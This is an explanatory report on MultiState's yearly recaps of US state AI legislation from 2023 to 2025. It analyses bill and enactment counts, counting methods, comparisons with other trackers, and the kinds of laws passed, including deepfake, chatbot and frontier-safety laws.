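# Bill Kramer's Yearly Recaps of US State AI Legislation, 2023 to 2025

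## Who Bill Kramer is and how MultiState counts AI bills

Bill Kramer is an American lawyer who heads the research services of MultiState, a firm that follows state legislatures for businesses and associations. In 2023 he launched MultiState.ai, a website on how state and local governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The site publishes a newsletter, a public bill tracker and occasional overviews of what legislatures did in a given year. The tracker, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, reports fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports 1,208 in 2025, of which 144 became law.

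The states matter because Congress has enacted so little on AI. According to MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025), the only major federal law specific to AI in the summer of 2025 dealt with sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI). Anyone who wanted to know what rules American AI companies faced had to follow 50 legislatures, each with its own calendar and procedure.

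### Kramer and his firm

Kramer joined MultiState in 2011 and is now a vice president and counsel, according to his MultiState staff profile, *Bill Kramer*. He advises clients on government affairs strategy, manages coalitions and writes a weekly newsletter, *Morning MultiState*. His earlier employers include the US Senate, the California State Assembly and California's Office of Legislative Counsel. He was also deputy executive director of the Council of State Chambers, the association of state chambers of commerce, and built its policy center. A speaker page from SHRM, the human resources association, also titled *Bill Kramer*, describes the same career in nearly the same words, so it adds little independent confirmation.

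Kramer sits on the AI, cybersecurity and privacy task force of the National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves state lawmakers and their staff. Before MultiState.ai, he organized the firm's 2020 public record of state and local responses to COVID-19. He later started a similar project on reproductive health care. The AI site's first update, MultiState's *AI Study Committees Emerge Across States Ahead of Legislative Session* (2023), described policymakers as being in an "education phase". At least 19 states had assigned a group or committee to study the technology, and few had gone further.

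MultiState makes its money by tracking legislation for clients. Its sales page, *Track Artificial Intelligence legislation in real time*, offers a tracking platform, a dedicated policy expert, and analysts who categorize every bill and summarize each new version. Readers can also subscribe to the AI site for fuller updates and access to the firm's experts. MultiState describes its customers as businesses and organizations, and says it has worked with them for 40 years. People outside that customer base also use its free bill counts. Pluribus News' *6 major AI bills passed in '24* (2024) took its bill total from MultiState, as did a summary of state AI law by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2025).

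MultiState's clientele shapes which laws the recaps examine closely. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) explains that the provisions that matter most to regulated companies and their government affairs staff are those that create specific compliance obligations. The detailed analysis therefore covers laws that place a mandate, meaning a specific duty, on a private developer (an organization that builds AI systems) or deployer (one that uses them in its business). Those laws were a minority of the year's total. Laws on police use of AI, or on crimes committed with it, are included in the totals, but their content gets much less coverage.

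MultiState also sells bill tracking, so it benefits when the number of bills looks large. It does caution alongside its numbers that, on average, less than 15% of the bills state lawmakers introduce become law.

### The recaps and their authors

The recaps came out at different points in the legislative year, and some are ordinary issues of the newsletter, which MultiState numbers by volume.

- Early November 2023: MultiState's *State AI Legislation* (2023), Vol. 3 of the newsletter, sorted more than 160 bills into six subject groups. It appeared shortly after President Biden's executive order on AI.
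- 8 November 2023: MultiState's *Major Issue Trends in 2023* (2023) introduced the firm's general recap of the year, in which AI was a small topic beside taxes, energy, immigration and much else. In the technology installment, MultiState (2023) counted 31 states that had considered AI legislation.
- Mid-May 2024: MultiState's *AI Legislation, By The Numbers* (2024), Vol. 27, took stock after 33 states had finished their sessions.
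- 21 November 2025: the report on enacted laws and their mandates, published while seven states were still in session.
- Mid-January 2026: the "2025 State of State AI Policy" post, Vol. 84, announced a longer report and updated the November figures. A shortened public version carries another title, MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*.

The January date for Vol. 84 is an inference from MultiState's site index, which lists the last changes to Vol. 83 on 9 January 2026 and to Vol. 85 on 23 January.

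There is no year-end recap for 2024. The closest is MultiState's *State AI Policy* (2024), Vol. 42, from November 2024, which briefly reviews the year and then discusses what 2025 might bring. Its running count was higher than the 2024 total MultiState later published. In MultiState's list of posts from that winter, the next two after this preview cover California's draft rules on automated decisions and bans on rent-setting software. Final 2024 figures are available only from the tracker page or the comparisons in the 2025 documents.

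It is harder to tell who wrote the recaps. MultiState credits its newsletter posts to "MultiState Associates", and the recaps name no author, although Vol. 27 and the November 2025 report both use "I". The best clue is the names of the image files attached to each post in MultiState's site index. Vol. 27 has a portrait file named for Bill. Vol. 3 and Vol. 42 have files named "max", which points to Max Rieper, the firm's director and counsel for technology and privacy policy. Vol. 84 has only charts and maps.

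Rieper has worked at the firm for two decades, and MultiState writes in his profile that his work "undergirds multistate.ai". If the portraits mark authors, he wrote the 2023 overview and the 2024 preview, and Kramer wrote the May 2024 count. That is a reasonable guess, but a portrait could also just show whose name went on the email. It is safest to treat the recaps as the firm's work, published on a site that Kramer founded.

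### How a bill becomes a state law

Every state legislature except Nebraska's has two chambers. A bill counts as introduced when a lawmaker files it in one of them. The chamber's leaders then send it to a committee, which can hold a hearing, amend the bill, vote on it or take no action. Most AI bills have ended in committee, including the vast majority of those from 2023, according to MultiState.

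A bill that clears committee goes to a vote of the full chamber. Many legislatures set a crossover deadline, the date by which a bill must pass its first chamber to be considered by the second. The second chamber then holds its own committee review and floor vote. If it amends the bill, the first chamber must agree to the changes. In May 2024, for example, the Louisiana House amended and unanimously passed a bill on sexual deepfakes that the Senate had already approved, so the bill then needed the Senate's consent again.

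The governor acts last and can sign the bill, veto it or, in many cases, let it become law by doing nothing. Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's broad AI bill, SB 205, which reached him in May 2024 and would have become law without his signature unless he vetoed it by 7 June. Other prominent bills failed late in the process. Connecticut's SB 2 passed the state Senate that year but died in the House after the governor threatened a veto. California's SB 1047, on the safety of the most powerful AI models, passed both chambers before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

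In Montana, for example, lawmakers had introduced 48 AI-related bills by late April 2025, about a week before the legislature was due to adjourn. The governor had signed two, six more had passed both chambers and were awaiting signature, and another two had passed only the chamber where they began. The other 38 had reached none of those stages.

A count of introduced bills gives all 48 the same weight. But filing a bill takes little effort, and some sponsors do it mainly to draw attention. MultiState observed that many of the 2023 bills on generative AI, including one in Massachusetts drafted with ChatGPT, were meant to bring attention to the issue. The number of introductions is therefore a fair measure of legislators' interest, but a poor predictor of how much law will pass.

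### Sessions and carry-over bills

State legislatures follow different calendars. In some states, a bill that has not passed when the year's session adjourns is dead, and its sponsor must file it again the next year. Roughly half the states allow carry-over bills, which are left pending in the first year of a two-year session and stay alive in the second. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. A Texas bill that failed in 2025 cannot be filed again until 2027, unless the governor calls a special session and puts the subject on its agenda.

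These differences affect comparisons between years. Lawmakers introduced AI bills in 45 states in 2024 and in all 50 in 2025. Montana's legislature, which had no regular session in 2024, introduced 48 in 2025. MultiState also noted before 2025 that odd years start the two-year cycle in most states, bring in new members eager to file bills and usually have longer sessions. Some of the increase from an even year to an odd one is therefore due to legislative schedules.

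Carry-over bills create a different problem. They need no new filing in their second year, so a list that includes them counts all live bills, not only new ones. Adding up two years of such lists would count some bills twice. Before the 2024 sessions, MultiState published a chart labeled in its file name as covering "prefiled and carried over" AI legislation. Prefiled bills are those that lawmakers submit before a session opens.

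MultiState assigns laws to legislative sessions, not strictly to calendar years. Most two-year sessions start in an odd year, such as 2025 to 2026, but New Jersey's and Virginia's ran from 2024 to 2025. As a result, the November 2025 list includes two Virginia laws signed in 2024. MultiState discloses this in the report but doesn't say there whether its 2024 total also includes them. Two laws out of well over a hundred barely change the result, but they could explain why someone checking the list against signature dates gets a slightly different number.

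### What counts as an AI bill

MultiState's definition is broad because of how the firm works. Each client wants different bills watched for different reasons, and analysts sort AI bills into dozens of internal subtopics. The public total merges all of these. In the method note that the firm reprinted in November 2025, "AI-related" takes in:

- bills on generative AI, and bills that set up groups to study AI policy;
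- "right to compute" bills, which protect access to computing tools, and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules;
- budget items that encourage AI investment or teach people to use AI;
- bills on related technologies, such as autonomous vehicles and facial recognition.

Some of the laws counted are minor. The 2024 total included a $2.8 million Iowa appropriation for certificate programs in AI and other technical subjects, and a Maryland law declaring an intent to evaluate whether the state could build an AI-based 3-1-1 portal, a contact point for public services. Each counts as one enacted law, the same as Colorado's SB 205.

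MultiState's definition of an AI bill has also changed. The overview of 2023 covered bills on social media algorithms, some of which targeted alleged political bias on platforms. In May 2024, MultiState left 77 autonomous vehicle bills out of its running total and reported them separately, but its 2025 definition includes such bills. The state figures never include bills in Congress.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy, counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI. Its report *The State of State AI* (2025) gives a total of 210 bills in 42 states for the same year in which MultiState found more than a thousand. MultiState's count is more useful for seeing how often AI comes up in state legislatures, and the Forum's is closer to the number of bills a company's lawyers would need to read.

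The last counting rule covers companion bills, which are matching bills that legislators in New York and several other states file in both chambers to pass one law. MultiState keeps New York's companions separate in its list of introduced bills but combines them in its list of enacted ones. For example, the state's 2025 law on rent-setting software is a single entry with two numbers, A 1417 and S 7882.

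This lowers the enactment rate, the number of bills enacted divided by the number introduced. If New York lawmakers filed ten pairs of companion bills and every proposal became law, MultiState would record 20 bills introduced and 10 enacted, a rate of 50%. Similarly, a state without companion bills that passes 10 of 100 proposals has a rate of 10%, but New York's rate would be 5% if it passed 10 of 100 proposals and each was filed in both chambers.

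New York and California led the country in AI bill introductions in May 2024, so the rule affects the national figure too. The share of distinct proposals that became law in 2025 must be somewhat higher than the 12% that MultiState's totals imply.

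## How many bills were introduced and enacted, and where

By MultiState's latest count, state lawmakers introduced 635 AI-related bills in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025, an increase of about 90%. The number enacted rose more slowly, from 99 to 144, or about 45%, so the share of bills enacted fell from 15.6% to 11.9%.

| Year | Introduced | Enacted | Enactment rate | States with AI bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
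| 2023 | fewer than 200 | no total given | – | 31 |
| 2024 | 635 | 99 | 15.6% | 45 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% | 50 |

The 2023 bill count is the least exact. MultiState counted over 160 bills in November 2023 but six months later gave the total as 150, and its tracker now lists fewer than 200. The November recap doesn't include the number of laws enacted. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), a survey study, reports 14 laws from 191 bills, a rate of about 7%. BSA, the trade association for business software companies, also gives a 2023 total of 191 bills in its *2024 State Summary on AI* (2024), so the figure of 14 laws probably comes from BSA too.

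MultiState's pages differ by one bill on the number introduced in 2024 (634 or 635) and the number enacted in 2025 (144 or 145), a difference too small to matter. In November 2025, MultiState reported 136 laws out of 1,136 bills and gave the share as 10%, but the correct figure is 12%. Anyone comparing the printed 10% with the January figures would think the rate had risen, when it had barely changed. The January update also has two rounding errors. It gives deepfake laws as 46% of the year's total and laws with mandates on private companies as 20%, but the counts, 67 and 28 out of 144, come to 47% and 19%.

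### Counts taken during the year

An enactment rate measured partway through the year is usually too low, because lawmakers file most bills in the first months and governors sign many of them much later. In mid-May 2024, 40 of 616 bills had become law. The number enacted later more than doubled, although MultiState had expected it to increase, "but not by a significant amount".

| Date of count | Introduced | Enacted | Rate |
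|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2024 | 616 | 40 | 6.5% |
| Around 1 June | nearly 650 | 55 | about 8.5% |
| Late September | 694 | 80 | 11.5% |
| Early October | 694 | 90 | 13.0% |
| Mid-October to November | 692 | 111 | 16.0% |
| Total given in 2025 | 635 | 99 | 15.6% |

Pluribus News published the June figures. The autumn figures come from the running counts in MultiState's newsletter, in its *Summer School*, *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* (2024) and *States Steer Autonomous Vehicle Legislation*.

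By mid-May 2024, 33 legislatures had adjourned, but California had not yet enacted an AI bill that year. Its governor had until 30 September to act on the bills that reached him, and he signed 18 that month. Those 18 make up almost a third of the 59 laws added between the May count and the final total.

The 2025 count also kept rising. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reported 986 bills in late April. By the summer, MultiState had counted 1,080, with less than 11% signed into law. MultiState's *California Writes the Playbook for AI Regulation* (2025) reported 1,093 in the autumn. The count reached 1,136 on 21 November and 1,208 the following January.

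MultiState added those last 72 bills when only seven legislatures were still in session. Some may be late filings in those states, and others may be older bills that analysts tagged later. The 2024 count, by contrast, fell by 57 bills and 12 laws between the November 2024 figures and those published a year later. The recaps don't explain either change.

These revisions affect the size of the increase. From the November 2024 count to the November 2025 count, introductions rose 64% (from 692 to 1,136) and laws rose 23% (from 111 to 136). The final totals are probably more accurate, since MultiState had more time to correct them, but they show larger increases. A cautious estimate is that introductions rose by roughly two thirds to nine tenths, and laws by roughly a quarter to a half.

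### Whether 2024 and 2025 are comparable

The clearest difference between the 2024 and 2025 counts is that MultiState left 77 autonomous vehicle bills out of its May 2024 count. MultiState's tracker shows its 2025 definition, which covers such bills, on the same page as the 2024 total of 635, so readers could easily assume that the 635 includes them too.

This is doubtful. If 77 of the 635 bills were about autonomous vehicles, only 558 would be about anything else, but MultiState had already found 616 such bills by May. It would have had to drop at least 58 of them later, which is possible, since it certainly dropped some bills. Adding 77 to 616 gives 693, almost exactly the count that MultiState gave in the autumn. This may be a coincidence, or MultiState may have added the vehicle bills to its total over the summer and removed most of them later. The "nearly 650" from June is hard to fit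 into that account, though, because adding 77 to it would give more than 720.

The count of 635 bills probably excludes autonomous vehicle bills. This is an inference, since MultiState hasn't said so. Its newsletter was treating those bills as AI-related by October 2024, which suggests the count might include them.

The effect on the trend is moderate. Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules* (2025) reported 67 autonomous vehicle bills in 25 states in 2025. Subtracting those from the 2025 total leaves 1,141 bills, 80% more than the 635 in 2024. Adding the 77 to the 2024 total instead brings it to 712 and reduces the increase to 70%.

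The legislative calendar also contributed to the growth in 2025, because Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas had no regular session in 2024. BSA's *2025 State AI Wave Building After 700 Bills in 2024* (2024) reports that Arkansas was the only other state without an AI bill that year. Montana's 48 bills in 2025 make up about 8% of the national increase of 573. The recaps give no comparable totals for the other three states, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from legislatures that hadn't met the year before.

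### Which states led

New York and California led in introductions in May 2024. MultiState gave no figures for either state at the time, but said in a later update that California had considered more than 50 bills. Other trackers also rank New York first. Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) found 128 AI bills in New York from 2019 to 2024, compared with 82 in California and 64 in Illinois. According to PYMNTS (2025), a Brookings Institution review of the first half of 2025 also ranked New York first, with 36. Companion bills inflate New York's numbers, and very few of its proposals pass. VCU found that three of the 128 were approved.

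As of May 2024, Utah had enacted seven of the 40 laws, more than any other state. MultiState later counted 14 AI laws in Utah since 2021, six of them from 2025. That leaves eight from 2021 to 2024, the same number VCU counted for the state. VCU calculated that Utah had approved 89% of the AI bills its lawmakers proposed.

California overtook Utah in September 2024 with 18 laws, but the figures in MultiState's announcement don't add up. At the top of the post, MultiState wrote that Governor Newsom had signed 13 bills in addition to seven from earlier in the month, "making the total 18", although the sum is 20. The list below has 18 entries, two of which have the same bill number. MultiState had counted six California AI laws before 2024, and the post gives 24 since 2018, which implies 18 for 2024. The other two may be the two autonomous vehicle bills that Newsom signed that year, which the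 list omits.

The ranking of states over several years uses a different unit. By January 2026 MultiState had recorded 271 "major actions" on AI, a category that includes regulations and governors' executive orders as well as laws:

| State | Major actions |
|---|---|
| California | 38 |
| Texas | 16 |
| Illinois | 15 |
| New York | 15 |
| Utah | 14 |

These five states have 36% of the total. Texas is second despite its biennial sessions. California's lead depends partly on its agencies, which finished two sets of AI rules in 2025, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*.

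MultiState's list of 271 laws, regulations and executive orders probably omits minor laws that its yearly totals include. The laws of 2024 and 2025 alone add up to 243, which would leave only 28 places on the list for every regulation, executive order and earlier law.

According to VCU's figures, legislatures under Democratic control produced about 70% of the bills proposed from 2019 to 2024 and 57% of those approved, while Republican ones produced 26% and 41%. Democratic legislatures therefore approved roughly one in eight of their bills, compared with one in four for Republican legislatures. New York accounts for some of the gap, because its 128 bills are about a fifth of the Democratic total.

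### How other trackers compare

In October 2024, BSA reported 693 bills and 113 laws, when MultiState had counted 692 and 111. The close match may not be independent confirmation, because BSA combined its own tracking with that of unnamed outside platforms, and MultiState sells such a platform. BSA also said that "just under 20 percent" of the bills became law, but 113 of 693 is 16%. A week before BSA released the 693 figure, Bloomberg Law's *AI Measures Expected at Forefront for State Legislatures in 2025* (2024) still reported BSA's earlier count of 407 bills in 41 states.

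New York University researchers provide a better check on the number of laws. They found 107 AI laws in 41 states in 2024, according to LexisNexis' *States Enact Slew of Tech Legislation in 2024* (2024). *The State of State Technology Policy* (2024), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, gives "more than 100". Both figures are close to MultiState's 99. *Regulating AI* (2026) gives 131, but this figure is less useful because the wording could mean either one year's laws or a running total up to 2024.

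VCU found fewer bills, 132 in 2023 and 470 in 2024. It used the annual AI lists of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), and its results for individual states suggest that those lists are narrower than MultiState's. For example, VCU shows no approved AI bill in Kentucky through 2024, but that year Kentucky lawmakers overrode their governor's veto to enact a law on autonomous vehicles, a subject for which NCSL has a database. In California, VCU found eight approvals in six years, fewer than half the number MultiState listed for September 2024 alone.

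The University of Michigan (2025) also gives a lower total for 2024, with 480 bills and 64 laws in states and territories. But its breakdown by status (adopted, enacted, adjourned, failed and pending) adds up to 524, so either some bills appear twice or one of the figures is wrong.

Of the 210 bills that the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) counted for 2025, 20 (about 9%) were law or had passed both chambers. FPF left out hundreds of bills that mention AI only in passing, update criminal codes, support workforce training or set up task forces. Those exclusions remove many of the deepfake laws and all the study groups that MultiState includes. The two trackers' counts of laws that regulate companies are much closer than their totals. MultiState found 28 laws with mandates on private developers or deployers, compared with FPF's 20. Brookings was similarly selective, counting 260 measures and 22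 laws in the first half of the year. Another PYMNTS article (2025) gives a broader estimate of roughly 1,000 bills and about 100 laws.

Only one series appears to contradict MultiState on 2024. *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States*, from the Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data (CAID) at the University of Denver, counts 64 "core" AI bills (those mainly about AI) in 2022, 328 in 2023 and 657 in 2025. CAID calls the 2025 figure nearly double the previous peak, which it treats as 2023. If 2023 was the previous peak, 2024 had fewer core bills than 2023, whereas MultiState and BSA both show totals more than tripling from 2023 to 2024.

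CAID's method may explain this. The center downloads files for whole legislative sessions and searches the bills' titles and texts for about 128 word patterns, according to its *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*. Many sessions last two years, so if CAID dates each bill by the year its session began, it would assign many bills from 2024 to 2023. CAID does not say which date it uses.

The totals in CAID's announcement are also hard to reconcile. It reports 2,736 core bills since 2019, but the figures for 2022, 2023 and 2025 add up to 1,049. That leaves 1,687 for 2019 to 2021, 2024 and whatever part of 2026 the data included. If 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2024 had no more than 328 bills each, they would account for at most 1,312, and the other 375 or more would have to come from 2026 or lack a date. The CAID series is too uncertain to show that activity fell in 2024.

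| Tracker | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | fewer than 200 bills | 635 bills, 99 laws | 1,208 bills, 144 or 145 laws |
| BSA | 191 bills, 14 laws | 693 bills, 113 laws | – |
| VCU | 132 bills | 470 bills | – |
| University of Michigan | – | 480 bills, 64 laws | – |
| FPF | – | – | 210 bills, 20 passed |
| CAID, core bills only | 328 bills | apparently under 328 | 657 bills |

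Most AI bills fail by every tracker's count. No tracker has a yearly enactment rate above about 16%, whether it includes every mention of AI or only rules for companies. MultiState and CAID, the two with figures for both 2023 and 2025, both show that 2025 was much busier. The jump in 2023 is also well supported, since BSA's total rose 440% from 2022 and CAID's rose roughly fivefold. Three trackers show growth from 2023 to 2024, but CAID's doubtful series does not.

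The evidence for the fall in the enactment rate from 2024 to 2025 comes only from MultiState, because no other tracker here has bills and laws for both years. The fall is fairly robust within MultiState's data. The 2024 rate is still about 15% after adding the 77 autonomous vehicle bills and the five state laws on the subject that MultiState named that year, and it is 16% using the November 2024 count. MultiState attributed the low share in 2025 to disagreement among lawmakers and resistance from industry. Carry-over bills are another possible explanation, because bills left pending in 23 states could still pass in 2026 without raising the 2025 rate. Some laws enacted in 2024 may likewise have started as bills in 2023.

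## What the enacted laws required

Almost half of the AI laws states enacted in 2025 dealt with deepfakes, and about one in five placed a mandate on private companies. The earlier years are harder to describe this way because MultiState sorted the 2023 bills and only some of the 2024 laws by subject. It didn't sort laws by who has to comply until November 2025.

### 2023: six subjects

MultiState's overview of 2023 put most of that year's bills into six categories: facial recognition, protection against bias, deepfakes, social media, government use of AI, and study groups. It gave a count only for deepfakes, the subject of 36 of the more than 160 bills. A few notable bills became law. Montana banned continuous facial surveillance by police and limited their other uses of facial recognition to certain crimes, with a warrant. Minnesota gave victims of sexual deepfakes a right to sue and set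 prison terms of up to five years for using deepfakes to influence an election. Connecticut and Texas ordered inventories of the AI systems their agencies use. None of the state laws named in the overview set rules for companies that build AI or use it in their business, though a New York City law did so by requiring bias audits for hiring tools.

MultiState's *The Three Phases of State AI Regulation*, from early 2024, claimed that a majority of 2023's 150 bills set up groups to study AI, and the May 2024 count called the 150 "mostly study bills". The 2023 overview makes this doubtful, though it gives no number for study bills. A majority would be at least 76 bills. With the 36 deepfake bills, that leaves at most 38 for the other four categories, and the overview names eight states with bills in just one of them, social media. The overview also lists study groups last, and some of its examples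 are executive orders or legislative committees that needed no bill. Study bills could still have been the largest category, especially if MultiState counted agency inventories as studies.

In his early 2024 post, Kramer argued that AI bills come in three phases: studies, then narrow bills on specific problems, then comprehensive bills. At the time, MultiState was tracking 227 deepfake bills, 70 study bills and 15 comprehensive ones.

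### 2024: deepfakes and one broad law

By mid-May 2024, MultiState had counted 40 enacted laws. Twenty-five were about deepfakes, seven only set up studies, two were for economic development and one was comprehensive. The remaining five fit none of these categories.

Deepfake bills were also more likely to pass. Lawmakers had enacted 25 of 297 (8.4%), compared with 15 of the other 319 bills (4.7%). One reason is that legislators could add AI-generated images to existing laws on revenge porn and child sexual abuse. MultiState called this a conduct-based approach, in which the new law makes clear that an already illegal act is still illegal when someone uses AI to do it.

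MultiState's *Dozens of AI Laws Go Into Effect* describes new rules in several states requiring disclaimers on political deepfakes. Mississippi's apply in the 90 days before an election, while Florida's apply all year. Louisiana's governor vetoed two deepfake bills that summer, citing the First Amendment.

The one comprehensive law was Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which took effect on 1 May 2024. According to MultiState's *Beyond Deepfakes*, it has two disclosure rules. People in professions licensed by the state's commerce department, such as psychologists and architects, must prominently tell clients when they are interacting with generative AI as part of a regulated service. Other businesses covered by the state's consumer protection laws must disclose it only if a customer asks. Failing to answer truthfully can bring a fine of up to $2,500 per violation. A company also can't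 escape liability under the consumer protection laws by blaming its AI system.

The act also created a state AI office with a "learning laboratory". Companies that join can apply for an agreement that eases some rules while they test a product, if they accept limits such as a cap on the number of users. MultiState called the act comprehensive because it covers many kinds of business, but its main requirement is disclosure.

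MultiState doesn't seem to have published a similar breakdown of the final 99 laws. For deepfake laws, the best substitute is Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025), which counts 52 by 10 July 2024. If MultiState's list includes all of these, deepfake laws made up more than half of the year's total.

The May breakdown also leaves out some of the most important laws for companies. Colorado's SB 205, signed later that month, requires deployers to adopt a risk management program and assess their systems for algorithmic discrimination. It had not yet taken effect when the 2025 recaps came out. California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the datasets they train models on, and Illinois restricted the use of AI in hiring.

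### 2025: who has to comply

For 2025, MultiState put each law in one of four categories.

| Type of law | November 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 65 | 67 |
| No mandate | 26 | 27 |
| Mandates on public bodies only | 19 | 22 |
| Mandates on private developers or deployers | 26 | 28 |
| Total | 136 | 144 |

Some of the laws impose no mandate, including a Mississippi law creating a study task force and a Connecticut law allowing tests of autonomous vehicles. Others apply to public bodies, such as California's SB 524, which requires police to disclose when they have used AI to write all or part of a report.

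Deepfakes lead the list partly because states considered many bills on them and enacted a relatively large share. By August 2025, MultiState had counted 68 enacted out of 301 deepfake bills (23%), compared with 13 of 64 on government use of AI (20%) and 9 of 83 on healthcare (11%). The figure of 68 is higher than either later count, so MultiState must have moved or removed some laws. In the same post, MultiState says that all 68 dealt with sexual deepfakes, which is probably a mistake. Of the 64 deepfake laws Ballotpedia had found by 10 July, 42 were about sexually explicit material and 8 about political communications.

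### The four groups of private mandates

MultiState's November report divides the 26 laws with private mandates by whether they mainly bind developers or deployers and by whether they are broad or narrow. A narrow law covers one industry, profession or type of product.

| Group | Laws | Example | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, broad | 4 | California SB 53 | Large AI developers must publish a safety framework |
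| Developers, narrow | 6 | California SB 243 | Companion chatbots need disclosures and a suicide prevention protocol |
| Deployers, broad | 1 | Utah SB 332 | Extends the AI Policy Act to July 2027 |
| Deployers, narrow | 15 | Nebraska LB 77 | Health insurance reviewers can't deny care based only on an algorithm |

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and company. The operator must say clearly that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. When the user is a minor, the operator must also provide a reminder every three hours to take a break, and take measures to prevent sexual content. The law exempts customer service bots, video game characters and voice assistants.

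The protections for minors have a gap. California doesn't require chatbot companies to verify users' ages, as Hayden (2026) points out in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a policy memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank on marriage and family life.

Four of the other narrow developer laws concern AI in therapy or chatbots that pose as health professionals, and another, from New York, requires companion chatbots to have a self-harm protocol. MultiState notes that laws in this group typically bind deployers too. Illinois's HB 1806, for example, restricts how licensed therapists use AI.

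Utah's SB 332, the only broad deployer law, postponed the repeal of the 2024 act and added no new duty. Another Utah law passed the same year, SB 226, narrowed that act's disclosure rules. According to FPF, the rules now apply only to "high-risk" interactions, those that people could reasonably rely on for significant financial, legal or medical decisions.

This group is nearly empty because bills modeled on Colorado's law all failed in 2025. As MultiState explained in January 2025, these bills would have required deployers to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination when AI plays a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and other important services. Deployers would also have had to write impact assessments and notify the people affected. MultiState warned that these requirements could produce "mountains of paperwork".

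Of the 15 narrow deployer laws, five concern healthcare, three chatbots, two sexual deepfakes and two pricing algorithms, with one each for schools, public utilities and food delivery. Nebraska's LB 77 applies to utilization review, in which an insurer or its agent decides whether a treatment is medically necessary. An algorithm can inform a decision to deny, delay or change care, but it can't be the only basis. Texas's SB 815 goes further and prohibits reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision at all.

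### The two frontier safety laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, to write and share safety reports. MultiState called these the year's "headline-grabbing" laws.

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company uses national and international standards and the industry's best practices. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This reporting matters because a company may use a powerful model for its own work before the public has access to it.

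The RAISE Act was awaiting the governor's decision when the November report came out, so it is not among the 26 laws. It is presumably one of the two that MultiState added in January. Hayden describes the act as requiring safety incidents to be reported to the state attorney general within 72 hours and banning the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. That ban would go well beyond the reporting duties in MultiState's summary of SB 53. However, MultiState reported last-minute negotiations over the RAISE Act, so Hayden's description may reflect an earlier version.

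### Where the categories break down

Some laws can be hard to put in a single category. Texas's SB 441 requires AI apps and websites that host deepfakes to remove sexual ones within 72 hours of a reasonable request. MultiState counts it as a deepfake law, not among the 26 laws with private mandates, even though it places a specific duty on private companies.

MultiState's 26 laws include California's AB 621, which makes services liable if they knowingly or recklessly help keep a deepfake pornography operation running. Such a service might not use AI, just as a website hosting someone else's images arguably isn't deploying it. The 26 also include Texas's HB 581, which requires age checks on websites with tools for making sexual images. MultiState acknowledges that a "small percentage" of the deepfake laws bind websites, but doesn't say how many. The problem could grow, because MultiState expected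 deepfake bills in 2026 to target AI platforms, payment processors and hosting services as well as the people who make the images.

The list also leaves out some laws in FPF's review of private-sector rules. Connecticut's SB 1295 regulates automated decisions through the state's privacy law. Montana's SB 212 requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure controlled by AI, though a plan prepared under federal rules meets this requirement.

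The list also includes laws that create little or no direct duty. California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, and New Mexico's HB 178 requires the state nursing board to write standards. The number of laws with private mandates is therefore approximate. Adding the omitted laws and the deepfake laws that bind websites would probably bring the November figure to about 30 or more, still a minority of the 136.

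### The numbers in the preemption debate

These counts became part of a national argument over federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The Next Web (2026) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until late March 2026, complained of "50 different states regulating this in 50 different ways". According to Hayden, Sacks also cited 1,200 AI bills introduced in the states "this year". That is close to MultiState's total for 2025, so he may have been using the previous year's number.

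Hayden replied that, according to MultiState's November figures, few of the bills had become law and only 26 of those laws "directly regulated AI companies". He also reviewed 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025, using data from MultiState and the National Conference of State Legislatures, and found that 33 of them, in 12 states, had rules specific to developers or deployers.

Nearly 90% of introduced bills failed, so Hayden is right that they are poor evidence of a burden on companies. But not all of MultiState's 26 laws from 2025 regulate AI companies. Ten are in its developer groups. The other sixteen are in its deployer groups, and many of those apply to businesses such as insurers, utilities and food delivery platforms. Hayden's own count of 33 seems to use a stricter standard than MultiState's, because the 26 laws from that one year come from 13 states.

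The best case for preemption doesn't depend on the number of bills, because one broad law in a large state can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. California's SB 53 is a single entry in MultiState's count, but a frontier developer has to comply with it even if the other 49 states do nothing. A count for one year also omits older laws that companies still have to prepare for or obey, including Colorado's SB 205. Companies also have to track pending bills and plan for rules that might pass.

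Some state laws also take incompatible approaches. Utah allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they aren't human and follow limits on advertising and the sale of user data. Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, including therapy offered online through AI, and Nevada prohibits AI from practicing mental healthcare. A company could therefore sell the same product in Utah but not in the other two states. Both Republicans and Democrats have raised concerns about such differences. When Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed SB 205, he hoped for federal regulation that would avoid a "patchwork" of state laws, according to MultiState.

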